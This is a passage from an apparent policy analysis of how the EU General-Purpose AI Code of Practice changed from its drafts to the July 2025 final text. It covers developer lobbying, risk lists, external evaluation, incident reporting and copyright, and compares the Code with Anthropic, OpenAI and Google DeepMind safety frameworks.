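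The US government and the largest US developers wanted similar things, but there is no public evidence that a company asked for the letter. The government had its own objections to EU digital rules, which President Trump had called "a form of taxation" in January. Its support strengthened the companies' position because the Commission now had to consider relations with Washington as well as the number of signatures.

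Nemitz and Oueslati argue that US companies also used their refusal to sign to signal support for their government. The European affairs committee of the French Senate used harsher language on 14 May. Its *Political opinion on the General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) accused technology companies of "blackmailing" the Commission over the Code and urged the Commission not to yield to other countries. The committee did not describe a specific threat. Meta's public warning in February would fit the accusation, but a company is free to refuse a voluntary code, and saying so in advance is ordinary bargaining.

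### The missed deadline and the companies' meeting

The Commission missed the legal deadline of 2 May for the final text. An EU official told Euronews that the Commission had received requests to extend the consultations, but apparently did not say who had made them. Critics and companies both had reasons to want more time, so the official's account does not show that developers caused the delay.

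Participants learned little about what would happen next. In an email that Kroet saw, the AI Office promised the text "ahead of August 2025". Stieffatre reported in *European Commission postpones publication of ‘General-Purpose AI Code of Practice’* that participants had no exact date, but that several experts involved in the drafting thought common ground was in sight. Working-group experts told Torchio and Goodger that transparency declined during this period, around the time of the third draft. The French senators also complained that the AI Office had shown participants only fragments of the template for summaries of training data, which it was preparing separately.

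In the second half of May, Amazon, IBM, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI met Werner Stengg, a member of Virkkunen's cabinet. They asked for a code "as simple as possible, so as to avoid redundant reporting and unnecessary administrative burden", according to minutes cited by Kroet (2025) in *US tech giants ask European Commission for simplest possible AI code*. The Commission published these minutes within about a week of the meeting, but it had been much slower to publish those of the developer workshops.

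This is the best-documented contact between developers and the Commission in the closing months. It shows that the six companies lobbied together and approached the Commission's political leadership as well as the chairs. Meta was still trying to influence the text more than three months after it publicly threatened not to sign.

The meeting is much weaker evidence of an effect on the Code. The quoted request did not name a specific measure, and the chairs had already announced in March that they wanted a simpler text. Almost any shortening between March and July would match what the companies asked for. Nemitz and Oueslati also advise scepticism when companies call a rule unworkable. They recall that Google once said it could not handle requests under the EU's right to erasure, but now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year. The example is a fair reason for caution, but it does not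 show whether a particular reporting duty in the Code was redundant.

### The call for a two-year delay

The Code's delay gave opponents of the AI Act's timetable a new argument. IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline* reports that at a meeting of EU ministers on 5 June, Poland suggested a possible pause and the Czech Republic wanted a delay of at least two years. Reports in May that the Commission was considering a pause had caused further speculation, which Torchio and Goodger attribute partly to the Commission's lack of transparency. They write that it had considered a pause only if there were problems with technical standards. MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025) describes a slightly broader position in June, when the Commission was open to a pause if the tools for complying with the Act were not ready.

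On 3 July, European companies asked Commission President von der Leyen for a two-year "clock-stop" that would postpone the duties for general-purpose models, due to start a month later, and those for high-risk AI systems. Bloomberg Law's *ASML, Airbus, Mistral Ask EU to Delay Start of AI Act Rules* (2025) reports signatories from more than 45 organisations, while heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation* counts 46 heads of companies, forums and associations. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* quotes their complaint about "unclear, overlapping" regulations. They wanted practical standards and guidance before enforcement began.

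The campaign extended beyond model developers. OODA Loop's *ASML, Airbus, Mistral ask EU to delay start of AI Act rules* also lists Mercedes-Benz, BNP Paribas, Lufthansa and Siemens Energy, which mainly use AI or build it into their products and services. Mistral AI, by contrast, develops general-purpose models and was on the reported list for the developer workshops. Three days earlier, Nemitz and Oueslati had cited its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, as saying that Europe's main problem was a fragmented market and slow adoption of AI rather than regulation. That view is compatible with wanting more time to comply.

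The companies' complaint about timing was reasonable, because the duties would start within weeks and they could not prepare properly for a code they had not seen. But a two-year pause was a large response to a delay of about ten weeks, and it would have postponed the AI Act's duties as well as the Code's advice on meeting them.

The Commission refused a general grace period and kept to the August date. On 9 July, a coalition of 43 associations urged it to maintain this position, according to Agence Europe's *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify*. In EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), the associations wanted the Commission to enforce the Act on time, although they noted that civil society had long criticised the Code for being "heavily influenced by industry".

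### Who saw the final text before publication

A separate group of critics had written to von der Leyen on 25 June. CADE's *European Commission faces pressure as deadline nears for AI Code of Practice* reports that more than 40 people and organisations signed the letter, including the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu. They urged her to resist lobbying against the Code and warned that several large developers had cut back their safety testing and transparency. According to CAIDP's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code*, they also wanted mandatory third-party testing and 100 staff for the AI Office's safety unit.

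Two days later, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI model providers invited to key meeting on EU code of practice* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers had been invited to a meeting on 2 July, where they would see the final version of the Code. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which took part in the plenary, mentioned workshops on 2 and 3 July in its account and complained that the copyright provisions "haven't been circulated" during the drafting. All three public drafts had copyright provisions, so CAIDP probably meant the revised version.

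The most serious accusation came on 30 June, when Nemitz and Oueslati wrote that the Commission had given a few leading US companies privileged access through bilateral meetings and "exclusive access to the latest version of the text". Nemitz had recently retired from the Commission, and Oueslati's organisation had followed the drafting closely, so both may have had good sources. But they named none, and did not say which companies had seen the text or when. Their article appeared before the 2 July meeting, so it is unclear whether they meant the presentation planned for that day or an earlier disclosure.

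Members of the European Parliament, including Benifei and Voss, made a similar accusation when the Code came out. In a letter quoted by IAPP, they asked why the Commission had not consulted Parliament on significant late changes "while most providers reportedly received the full text of the final draft". As "reportedly" indicates, they were repeating this claim without independently confirming it. The claim also concerns most developers, rather than the few US companies that Nemitz and Oueslati had in mind.

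Neither the Commission nor the companies seem to have answered these charges in detail. Regnier's denial of "structural favouring" dates from April, before the events in question. Boniface de Champris of CCIA Europe, an industry group whose members include large technology companies, complained that companies were "in the dark" with so little time left. He was speaking about the whole framework, including guidance the Commission had yet to publish, so his remark doesn't contradict the reports that developers saw the Code early.

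The Commission had an understandable reason to show developers the text, since it wanted their signatures within weeks and no company would sign a document it had not read. Showing it to rightsholders and civil society at the same time would have met that need without giving developers an advantage. If developers could still ask for changes on 2 July, they had a last opportunity that most participants apparently lacked. Comparing the version prepared for that meeting with the one published eight days later would reveal any late changes, but the earlier version is not public.

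## The final text of July 2025 compared with the drafts

The final text, released by the Commission on 10 July 2025, was stricter than the third draft on some points and more lenient on others. It was also more compact, with ten safety commitments instead of the 16 the Commission had announced in March. That number is a poor measure of how demanding the Code became, because several former commitments survive as measures or in appendices. Unlike the December draft, the final text has no boxes in which the chairs explain their changes, so their reasons are harder to establish than the changes themselves.

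### The new risk list

In place of the lists of compulsory and optional risks, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the final safety chapter, combined a short fixed list with a duty to search for other risks. Every developer that signs the chapter must assess four "specified systemic risks":

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes attacks or accidents involving such materials much easier or more harmful.
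- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale, for example against critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

These are the same four risks as in March. Manipulation stayed on the list although Microsoft had asked the chairs to make it optional.

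The larger change concerns all other risks. A signatory must now look for them in three steps:

1. It compiles a list of risks that could come from the model and could be systemic. They fall under five types, which are risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.
2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk on the list.
3. It decides which of them are systemic.

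For the first step, the signatory must draw on examples in an appendix, including major accidents, public mental health, privacy, non-discrimination, the environment, democratic processes, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. It must also take account of past incidents, what it knows about similar models, and information from the AI Office. If it concludes that a risk is systemic, it must analyse it and decide whether it is acceptable, as it does for the four specified risks. The main difference is that the signatory must use tiers based on the model's capabilities for the specified risks, but may use other criteria for the rest if tiers don't suit them.

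The final wording is firmer than the second draft's, and signatories must describe their search in the Model Report. As a result, the AI Office can now notice if a developer ignores privacy.

Torchio and Goodger welcomed the new approach and wrote that the final version "does not distinguish between systemic risks". This is slightly overstated, because four risks count as systemic automatically and all others only after the developer's own analysis.

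### Fundamental rights and discrimination

Risk to fundamental rights is one of the five types of risk, with non-discrimination given as an example. The appendix also lists "discriminatory bias" as a possible source of systemic risk, along with capabilities that could cause serious and persistent violations of fundamental rights.

A developer could still leave discrimination out of the full assessment. It would have to draw on the example when compiling its list, but could then argue, as it could have under the March draft, that its model's bias is not specific to high-impact capabilities. The final text is thus stricter on discrimination than the March draft but less strict than the December draft, which required every signatory to assess it.

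In a statement on the day of publication, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the safety chairs called this link to the most advanced capabilities "the core component" of the AI Act's definition. They suggested that one way to keep the rules focused was for the Commission to announce that it would apply the duties only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities, which would exclude most cases of discrimination.

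The legal view in the statement could also have led the chairs to make discrimination optional in March without any request from Google or Microsoft. But they published that view four months after the change, and developers' arguments may have helped form it.

The two companies had less success with their broader principle that the Code should cover only risks that a developer can deal with in the model itself. The second draft, from the European Commission, partly reflected this principle, since its considerations for choosing risks included whether a developer could assess a risk and whether some developers already did. The final appendix includes neither consideration, but it does include a risk's tendency to grow with the model's reach, which could support the case for assessing discrimination in a widely used model.

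The new procedure partly meets the demands that the AI Act's negotiators and the 16 civil society signatories made in their letters in the spring. They had objected that developers could choose whether to consider most risks to fundamental rights. As with developers' requests, the match does not prove that the letters caused the change.

### What the chairs dropped or reduced

The final text no longer has a separate commitment to adequacy assessments, in which a developer checks whether its Safety and Security Framework is still good enough, but it still requires them. A signatory must assess both the Framework's adequacy and its own adherence to it every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think that either has weakened. Torchio and Goodger write that the final text no longer includes adequacy assessments, but this is true only of the separate commitment.

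The final text weakened whistleblower protection more. The first two drafts gave it its own section. Under Commitment 8 of the final text, signatories promise to promote a "healthy risk culture", and the chairs list seven examples of indicators. These include active reporting channels, a yearly reminder of the company's whistleblower policy, and no retaliation against people who give authorities information about systemic risks. A company could promote its risk culture in other ways, so none of the seven is required in itself.

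The EU's whistleblower directive applies regardless of the Code, but the safety chairs' statement named whistleblower protection as a gap in EU law and asked the AI Office to set up a dedicated channel that allowed anonymous reports. The chairs also mentioned "challenging legal constraints" on their work, but did not say that these were why they had removed the commitment.

A later legal analysis, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), treats promoting a healthy risk culture as a requirement and recommends priorities for implementing it. The analysis concentrates on another part of Commitment 8, the division of responsibilities within the company, because its authors thought this needed the most clarification.

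Reporting before release also became weaker. The second draft had already moved the deadline for the Model Report to the day of release, and the final text allows a further delay of up to 15 business days. To delay, a signatory must send an interim report with its reasons for going ahead, and the AI Office must consider the signatory to be acting in good faith. The AI Office receives the signatory's general Framework earlier, since the signatory must finalise it at least two weeks before release and share it within five business days. But the Framework describes how the signatory manages risk, and officials may not see a particular model's test results until customers are already using the model.

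The public will also see less than it would have under the first draft. Developers have to publish only summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The developer initially decides whether and how much publication is necessary.

Several requirements that Microsoft had criticised in April also became lighter:

- **Languages:** the final text has no rule that developers evaluate multilingual models in all major European languages.
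- **Staff qualifications:** a PhD is only one of several indicative qualifications for evaluators, and equivalent experience is enough.
- **Customers' products:** developers must monitor a model in their own products, but monitoring its use in other companies' products is not an express duty.
- **Near misses:** signatories do not have to report each one. They must include data on near misses in an incident report if the two are probably connected, and a near miss can be a reason to reassess a model.

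The changes to qualifications and near misses seem reasonable. The monitoring rule is more debatable, because a developer that sells access to its model mainly through other companies could miss much of the harm the model causes.

### Where the final text is stricter

Developers now have fixed deadlines for reporting serious incidents, where the second draft had only required them to avoid "undue delay". The deadline depends on the harm:

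| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The period begins when the developer learns that its model was involved. Breaches of fundamental rights are again among the incidents that a developer must look for, after the chairs left them out of their examples in December. Developers must also keep their records for at least five years instead of 12 months.

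The final text is also stricter than the European Commission's November text about when a company may proceed. The November text left room for a cost-benefit analysis, while the final text allows a company to proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for uncertainty. The company still sets the criteria for what is acceptable, so the rule constrains a company less if its criteria are lenient.

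### Copyright

The final copyright chapter has five measures, down from six in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The chairs removed the measure on third-party datasets, whose checks had already been reduced in March. Microsoft had asked for this removal in February, although rightsholders had also criticised the measure for being too weak.

The chairs did, however, strengthen the rules on opt-outs. Developers must still obey robots.txt. According to Marcelin and Apraxine, they must also "identify and comply with" other appropriate machine-readable protocols, where the March draft had asked only for best efforts. IAPP reports that signatories also promise not to circumvent paywalls and other technical barriers, and to exclude from their crawling websites known for publishing works without permission. The EU is to maintain a list of these sites.

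Rightsholders had feared that developers would cite the Code as evidence that they obeyed copyright law. The introduction to the final measures, available from artificialintelligenceact.eu, makes this harder by stating that the measures "do not affect compliance with Union law on copyright".

### External evaluation from the first draft to the last

Of the safety measures, external evaluation before release shows the changes of direction most clearly. The first draft required "sufficient independent expert testing", especially for the most severe risks. Outsiders could test the model's capabilities, review the developer's evidence, or both.

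After developers objected, partly because they feared a system of prior approval, the chairs narrowed the duty in the second draft. A developer needed outside assessors only if its model might add risk beyond models already on the market, or if it could not assess the risk properly itself. It could also disagree with the assessors' conclusions if it explained why in the Model Report. The chairs wrote that they had "tried to clarify that providers need not follow" outside recommendations.

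The third draft, published in March, still required evaluation in some cases, despite continued objections from Microsoft. It also mentioned "safe originator models" among the things to consider in a risk analysis, which was probably a step towards the comparison with earlier models in the final text.

The final text turned the rule around. External evaluation is now the default for every systemic risk that a developer identifies, in addition to its internal tests, and the developer must justify an exception. There are two:

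- **A similarly safe model:** the new model poses no materially greater risk than a suitable earlier one.
- **No available evaluator:** the developer searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and could not appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Evaluators must be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the developer, which apparently excludes its own staff. Google had asked for "independent testing" instead of third-party assessment. If it meant that employees from another team could do the testing, the chairs did not grant the request.

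The outside evaluators should receive adequate time, information and computing resources. Where appropriate, they also get access to the model's internal activity and to a version with few or no safeguards. The chairs suggest at least 20 business days for most evaluations. A developer may not store or analyse what the evaluators type into the model, or what it produces, without their express permission. This should make it harder for the developer to prepare the model for the evaluators' questions.

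The developer still makes the final decision on release. It must attach any available reports from external evaluators to the Model Report, if confidentiality rules allow, and explain whether and how their findings affected the release. The Code does not require the evaluators or the AI Office to approve the release, so the final text gives less reason to fear prior approval than the November draft did.

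After releasing a model, developers must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to its most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. Microsoft had asked for alternatives such as bug bounties. The chairs included bug bounties as an example of monitoring but kept the duty to give access. The exception for similarly safe models applies here too.

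### Which models are "similarly safe"

The test for the exemption is more complicated, and in one respect easier to pass, than the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) suggests. The paper, part of a comparison of developers' practices, describes the exemption as covering models "already proven comparably safe".

A developer first needs a safe reference model. A model can qualify if it has gone through the Code's full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a Model Report sent to the AI Office. It can also qualify without being assessed under the Code if it was on the market before the Safety and Security chapter came out. In both cases, the developer must know enough about the model and have no other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable. A developer is presumed to know enough about its own models, and about a competitor's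 model if it has the weights and all the other information needed for a full assessment. With less access to a competitor's model, the developer would have to justify in its Model Report why it knows enough.

The new model must then meet three conditions, separately for each risk:

1. The developer does not foresee a materially different way in which the model could cause harm.
2. On relevant, state-of-the-art but inexpensive benchmarks, the new model scores no higher than the reference model. The developer may disregard small increases that do not materially raise the risk.
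3. No known difference between the models, for example in their safeguards, gives reason to expect a material increase in risk.

Suppose a developer releases a large model after the full process, including external evaluation. Six months later it wants to sell a smaller, cheaper version trained on the large model's answers. The smaller version has the same safeguards and no new tools, and scores lower on tests of virology, hacking, manipulation and autonomous work. It should qualify for the exemption from external evaluation for all four specified risks, but the developer would still write a Model Report and justify the comparison in it.

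Suppose the developer instead trains the large model further so that it can operate a computer alone for several days. Its virology scores do not change, but it solves many more hacking tasks. This model fails the second condition for cyber offence. It probably fails the first and third for loss of control, since it can act for longer without supervision. Outside evaluators would have to test it for both risks. The developer might still claim the exemption for biological weapons, if longer unsupervised work would not make the model more useful to someone trying to build such a weapon.

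Most flagship models will probably resemble the second example, because companies release them to offer new capabilities. Torchio and Goodger make a similar argument and expect that external assessment may become the norm for new models. The exemption is more open to abuse in borderline cases, because the developer chooses the benchmarks and decides which increases are small, and the AI Office may receive the developer's reasoning only on the day of release. If a reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

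### Ten provisions across the four texts

The table tracks ten provisions on risks, testing, governance and copyright. Each was publicly disputed or changed notably, and its development through all four texts is at least roughly known. "Opposed" means that Google, Microsoft or developers as a group objected in a public document. The last column compares the final text with the first draft, except for performance indicators, which it compares with the second.

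| Provision | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text | Opposed by developers? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing discrimination | Compulsory | Compulsory | Optional | In full only if the developer finds it systemic | Yes | Weakened |
| Assessing manipulation | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Yes | Kept |
| Searching for other systemic risks | Voluntary | Unclear how binding | For "potential consideration" | Required | In part | Strengthened |
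| External evaluation before release | "Sufficient" testing | Required in two situations | Required in some cases | Required, with two exceptions | Yes | Kept |
| Performance indicators | Almost none | More than 60 | None | None | Yes | Dropped |
| Reporting near misses | Required | Voluntary | Required, according to Microsoft | Only data connected with a serious incident | Yes | Weakened |
| Copyright checks on third-party datasets | Reasonable checks | Assess compliance | Ask about crawlers | None | Yes | Dropped |
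| Obeying robots.txt | Required | Required | Required | Required | In part | Kept |
| Whistleblower protection | Separate measure | Separate commitment | Still included | Examples only | Not known | Weakened |
| Checking the Framework's adequacy | Every year | Every six months | Still included | Every year | Not known | Kept |

Developers had opposed eight of the ten provisions at least in part. The chairs dropped two of these, weakened two, kept three and strengthened one, so developers got some or all of what they wanted in half the cases.

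This count is only indicative. The Code contains dozens of measures, and a different ten could give a different result. The table also gives robots.txt the same weight as external evaluation, although they differ greatly in cost and importance. If the baseline were the second draft, external evaluation and near misses would count as strengthened, and the adequacy check as weakened. Some entries are also matters of judgement. For example, manipulation counts as kept because it remained compulsory, but its definition is narrower than the first draft's, which also covered misinformation.

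### How others judged the final text

Torchio and Goodger's brief for the European Policy Centre called the Code "an acceptable compromise" and a first step towards greater safety. They also found that the chairs had made significant concessions, particularly in the last few months. For the next review, they recommended introducing interim Model Reports before release, restoring the whistleblower protections, and adding risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination, to the list of risks. They also wanted the copyright measures to cover more than web crawling, since developers obtain data in other ways, such as from their platforms' users.

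Their criticism of late reporting is well founded, but they exaggerate when they write that the final text removed "any safeguards against systemic risks throughout model development". A signatory must assess risks throughout development and run lighter evaluations at set points, but it chooses these points itself, so the frequency of testing could vary widely.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that had signed the civil society letter in the spring, was more critical. Torchio and Goodger cite its response of 15 July, by Gaia Marcus, to support the view that the Code gives developers too much freedom to shape their own compliance. They report that civil society organisations and rightsholders also saw compromises that weakened transparency and failed to protect people's rights. According to Marcelin and Apraxine, both groups acknowledged improvements but remained dissatisfied.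 The rightsholders' reaction is understandable, because they had gained firmer rules for crawlers but lost the only measure on datasets collected by third parties.

Organisations concerned mainly with AI safety were more positive. *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, said the Code would probably make leading developers' practices safer. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* called it a strong foundation, but asked for more guidance on identifying systemic risks and more detail on external evaluations. The safety chairs, who were judging their own work, considered their chapter the best framework of its kind in the world.

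Industry was divided over the final text. The trade association CCIA Europe said in a press release, quoted by IAPP, that the Code was still too prescriptive and went beyond the AI Act. CCIA's Boniface de Champris acknowledged that the safety measures were simpler, but thought the rules on copyright complaints and opt-outs had got worse. The Information Technology Industry Council, another trade association, said companies would have to decide whether the Code was workable. Other representatives of large technology companies welcomed the changes, according to Marcelin and Apraxine.

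Several members of the European Parliament made a complaint nearly opposite to CCIA's. In a letter quoted by IAPP, they alleged that the Commission had allowed last-minute removals affecting public transparency and had accepted weaker provisions on assessing and reducing risk. Axel Voss, one of the members, said the Code narrowed the scope of the AI Act and created legal uncertainty.

Both complaints can be partly right, since they concern different provisions. The AI Act requires state-of-the-art evaluations but does not expressly require outside evaluators or a 20-day search for them, so the Code is more specific than the law on this point. Adding detail is the purpose of a code of practice, and a company that objects to a particular method may use another adequate one. CCIA would therefore have a stronger argument if it could show that a measure served no duty in the Act. The lawmakers'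 case is strongest on discrimination, because the Act mentions fundamental rights in its definition of systemic risk, but a signatory can still conclude from its own analysis that it need not assess discrimination in full.

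## Which ideas from developers' own safety frameworks are in the final text

Much of the Safety and Security chapter consists of measures that the largest developers had already publicly promised to take. Three companies had published policies on dangerous AI capabilities before the AI Office began recruiting participants. In May 2024, those three and 13 others agreed to each publish such a policy. These company safety frameworks could influence the Code without lobbying because the chairs could read them directly.

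### The frameworks before the drafting

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) was the first of these frameworks and took effect on 19 September 2023. It sorts models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Each level pairs a set of dangerous capabilities with the precautions needed for models that have them. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2, which covers models that show early signs of such capabilities but are not yet reliable enough to add much risk. The company promised to pause training or delay a release if it could not meet the precautions for the next level.

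OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in December 2023. It grades a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in each of cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI would grade each model with and without safeguards. It would release a model only if the grade with safeguards was medium or lower, and continue developing it only if that grade was high or lower.

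Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) announced Google DeepMind's framework on 17 May 2024 in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*. A critical forum post, *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, counts seven "Critical Capability Levels" in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. According to a copy of the announcement, *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, the company aimed to implement the framework fully by early 2025, when the Code's chairs were working on their third draft.

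The idea for these policies came partly from outside the companies. Anthropic credited the general approach to the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a non-profit that tests models and is now called METR. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* also refers to a government request that companies publish their safety policies.

The request became an international promise on 21 May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that 16 companies had accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, and others joined later, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The full text, in AGORA's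 *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also commits companies not to develop or release a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below their own thresholds.

The Paris deadline fell between the second and third drafts of the Code. In an explanatory text on the third draft, the chairs cited frameworks from nine companies, listed in a footnote to the civil society letter published by CDT. At least two, from Cohere and xAI, date from February 2025, so both companies could have read the first two drafts of the Code before finishing their frameworks. Where those frameworks resemble the Code, the companies may have borrowed from the chairs. The first versions of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks are better evidence of developers' influence because they came before the Code.

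### The old promises and the new text

The Future of Life Institute reproduces the final Safety and Security chapter in full. Its wording is often close to that of the earlier documents:

| Idea | Before the drafting | Final text of the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Written framework | Seoul: "a safety framework focused on severe risks" | "a state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework" |
| Thresholds | Seoul: thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" | Risk tiers "defined in terms of model capabilities" |
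| Safeguards tied to thresholds | Anthropic: each level "requires more stringent safety, security, and operational measures" | Safeguards needed "once each systemic risk tier is reached" |
| Forecasts | Anthropic: "internal forecasts of models' capabilities" | "estimates of timelines" for passing the highest tier reached so far |
| Security of model weights | Anthropic: "non-state attackers are unlikely to be able to steal model weights" | Protection against "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors" |
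| Report at release | Anthropic: "publicly share evaluation results after model deployment where possible" | A Model Report with "a detailed justification" for accepting the risks |
| Choice of risks | OpenAI: "Cybersecurity", "CBRN", "Persuasion", "Model autonomy" | "Cyber offence", "Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear", "Harmful manipulation", "Loss of control" |

The Code most closely matches developers' own safety frameworks in its general design. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker uses the names of the company policies and the Code's Safety and Security Framework interchangeably. The guest commentary in AI Frontiers also calls the Framework similar to existing company policies.

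One of the Code's rules about thresholds is especially similar to a promise Anthropic made in 2023. The Code requires a developer's tiers to include at least one that its model has not yet reached. Anthropic had promised to define level 4 before it trained a level 3 model, and so on for higher levels. Both rules make a company decide what would be too dangerous before it has a valuable model that might fit that description.

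The Code's safety margin also has a precedent. Anthropic planned to test its models whenever "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better training methods, had grown fourfold. It aimed to design the tests to trigger a warning at one sixth of the level that worried it. For example, if a model would become dangerous at 60 units of effective compute, the tests should trigger a warning from 10 units onwards. A model tested at 9 units, just below that point, would next be tested at 36, still well below 60. Google DeepMind used the same sixfold buffer.

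The chairs' first draft gave fourfold growth as an example of when to test a model, a figure that probably came from Anthropic's policy. The final text has no such number. Developers choose the size of their safety margin, but the margin must allow for tests that underestimate a model's capabilities and for safeguards that fail.

Anthropic and OpenAI intended their forecasts for internal use. Anthropic's were "not hard commitments" and were meant to inform its executives and board, while OpenAI planned to include early warnings in a monthly internal report. The Code also requires forecasts, but developers must give them to the AI Office, along with their reasons, assumptions and uncertainties. In April 2025, Microsoft complained about having to supply forecasts.

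The Code's security measures resemble Anthropic's because both draw on a RAND report on protecting model weights. Anthropic had worked out its measures with the people writing it, and the Code mentions the report as relevant guidance. The Code defines the outside attacker more precisely than Anthropic did, as a group comparable to about ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. OpenAI had only listed what tighter security "might require".

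The Code's four specified risks correspond almost one to one to OpenAI's 2023 risk categories. The Code puts self-replication and automated AI research under loss of control, whereas OpenAI had put them under autonomy. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, has only three tracked categories, which no longer include persuasion, but the chairs kept manipulation in the Code three months later.

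### One threshold in the Code's terms

Anthropic brought its existing threshold for misuse under the Code. A model reaches level 3 if access to it would "substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm" compared with access to search engines and textbooks alone. Anthropic took catastrophic harm to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model also reaches level 3 if someone could bring out the dangerous ability with further work costing less than 1% of what the model cost to train. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests therefore doesn't keep it below the threshold, because an attacker could probably undo that training cheaply.

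Anthropic first concentrated on biological weapons. Under the Code, a developer would handle this threshold as follows:

1. **Risk:** It assesses biological weapons because they are among the specified systemic risks. The Code describes the danger partly as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors".
2. **Scenario:** It works out how harm could occur, for instance if someone with basic training in biology used the model to produce a known virus.
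3. **Tier:** It enters the threshold in its Framework as a risk tier. Tiers must be measurable and "substantially" is not, so it needs a test. One option is a human uplift study, which compares how well people perform a task with and without the model. Anthropic had described such experiments in 2023, and the Code lists them as an example.
4. **Evaluation:** It tries to bring out the model's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could. This requirement does the job of Anthropic's 1% rule.
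5. **Safeguards:** It applies the protections its Framework prescribes for that tier. Anthropic's included expert testers who spend at least dozens of hours on each subject and fail to obtain seriously useful help.
6. **Decision:** It judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, with a safety margin, and justifies its conclusion in the Model Report.

The Code keeps the threshold from developers' frameworks almost unchanged. It calls for better evidence that a model is above or below the threshold, but does not specify how much extra help to an attacker is too much. It also has no equivalent of Anthropic's scale of deaths and damage.

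The Code's procedure for changing the threshold is stricter than the one in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic could revise its policy with its board's approval, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company. A signatory to the Code doesn't need the AI Office's prior permission to revise its Framework, but it must record what it changed and why, and give the Office the new version within five business days of approving it. If a company raised a threshold just before a release, the AI Office would therefore have evidence of the change.

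### What the companies had not promised

The Code gives a regulator a much larger role than the companies had given one. In Seoul, they agreed that if they could not publish details, they would share them "as appropriate" with "trusted actors", including their home governments. Most of the largest developers have their headquarters in the United States, so their home government was the US government. OpenAI also promised to keep giving governments access for testing, but did not name any. Neither promise guaranteed the EU any information.

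Signatories of the Code must give the AI Office their full Framework and a Model Report for each model. Model Reports require considerably more than system cards, although the speaker in the FAR.AI talk described them as "basically system cards". A developer must state the conditions under which its argument for safety would no longer hold, and outline how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. It must also supply at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Officials can use these samples to check whether a low score reflects a harmless model or a badly designed test.

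On incidents, Anthropic had promised to exchange information with other AI companies and to fix dangerous weaknesses promptly. The Code requires a developer to send the authorities a first report within two to 15 days, an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The duty to report comes from the AI Act rather than from company practice.

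Outside testing was common but largely at the companies' discretion. Anthropic had developed tests of autonomy with ARC Evals. OpenAI promised independent audits, but its own advisory group, management or board would decide how often. In two example scenarios, OpenAI added the condition "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found". The Code has a similar exception to its external evaluation rule, but only for developers that searched early and found nobody.

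Companies had also begun to assign responsibility for risk. Anthropic appointed a Responsible Scaling Officer, who reported to its board and trust every quarter. At OpenAI, a specialist team did the testing and an advisory group made recommendations, but the chief executive or a delegate made the decisions, which the board could overrule. The Seoul commitments mention "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" without specifying any roles.

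The Code distinguishes four responsibilities:

- **Oversight:** supervising how the company manages risk, for example through a board committee.
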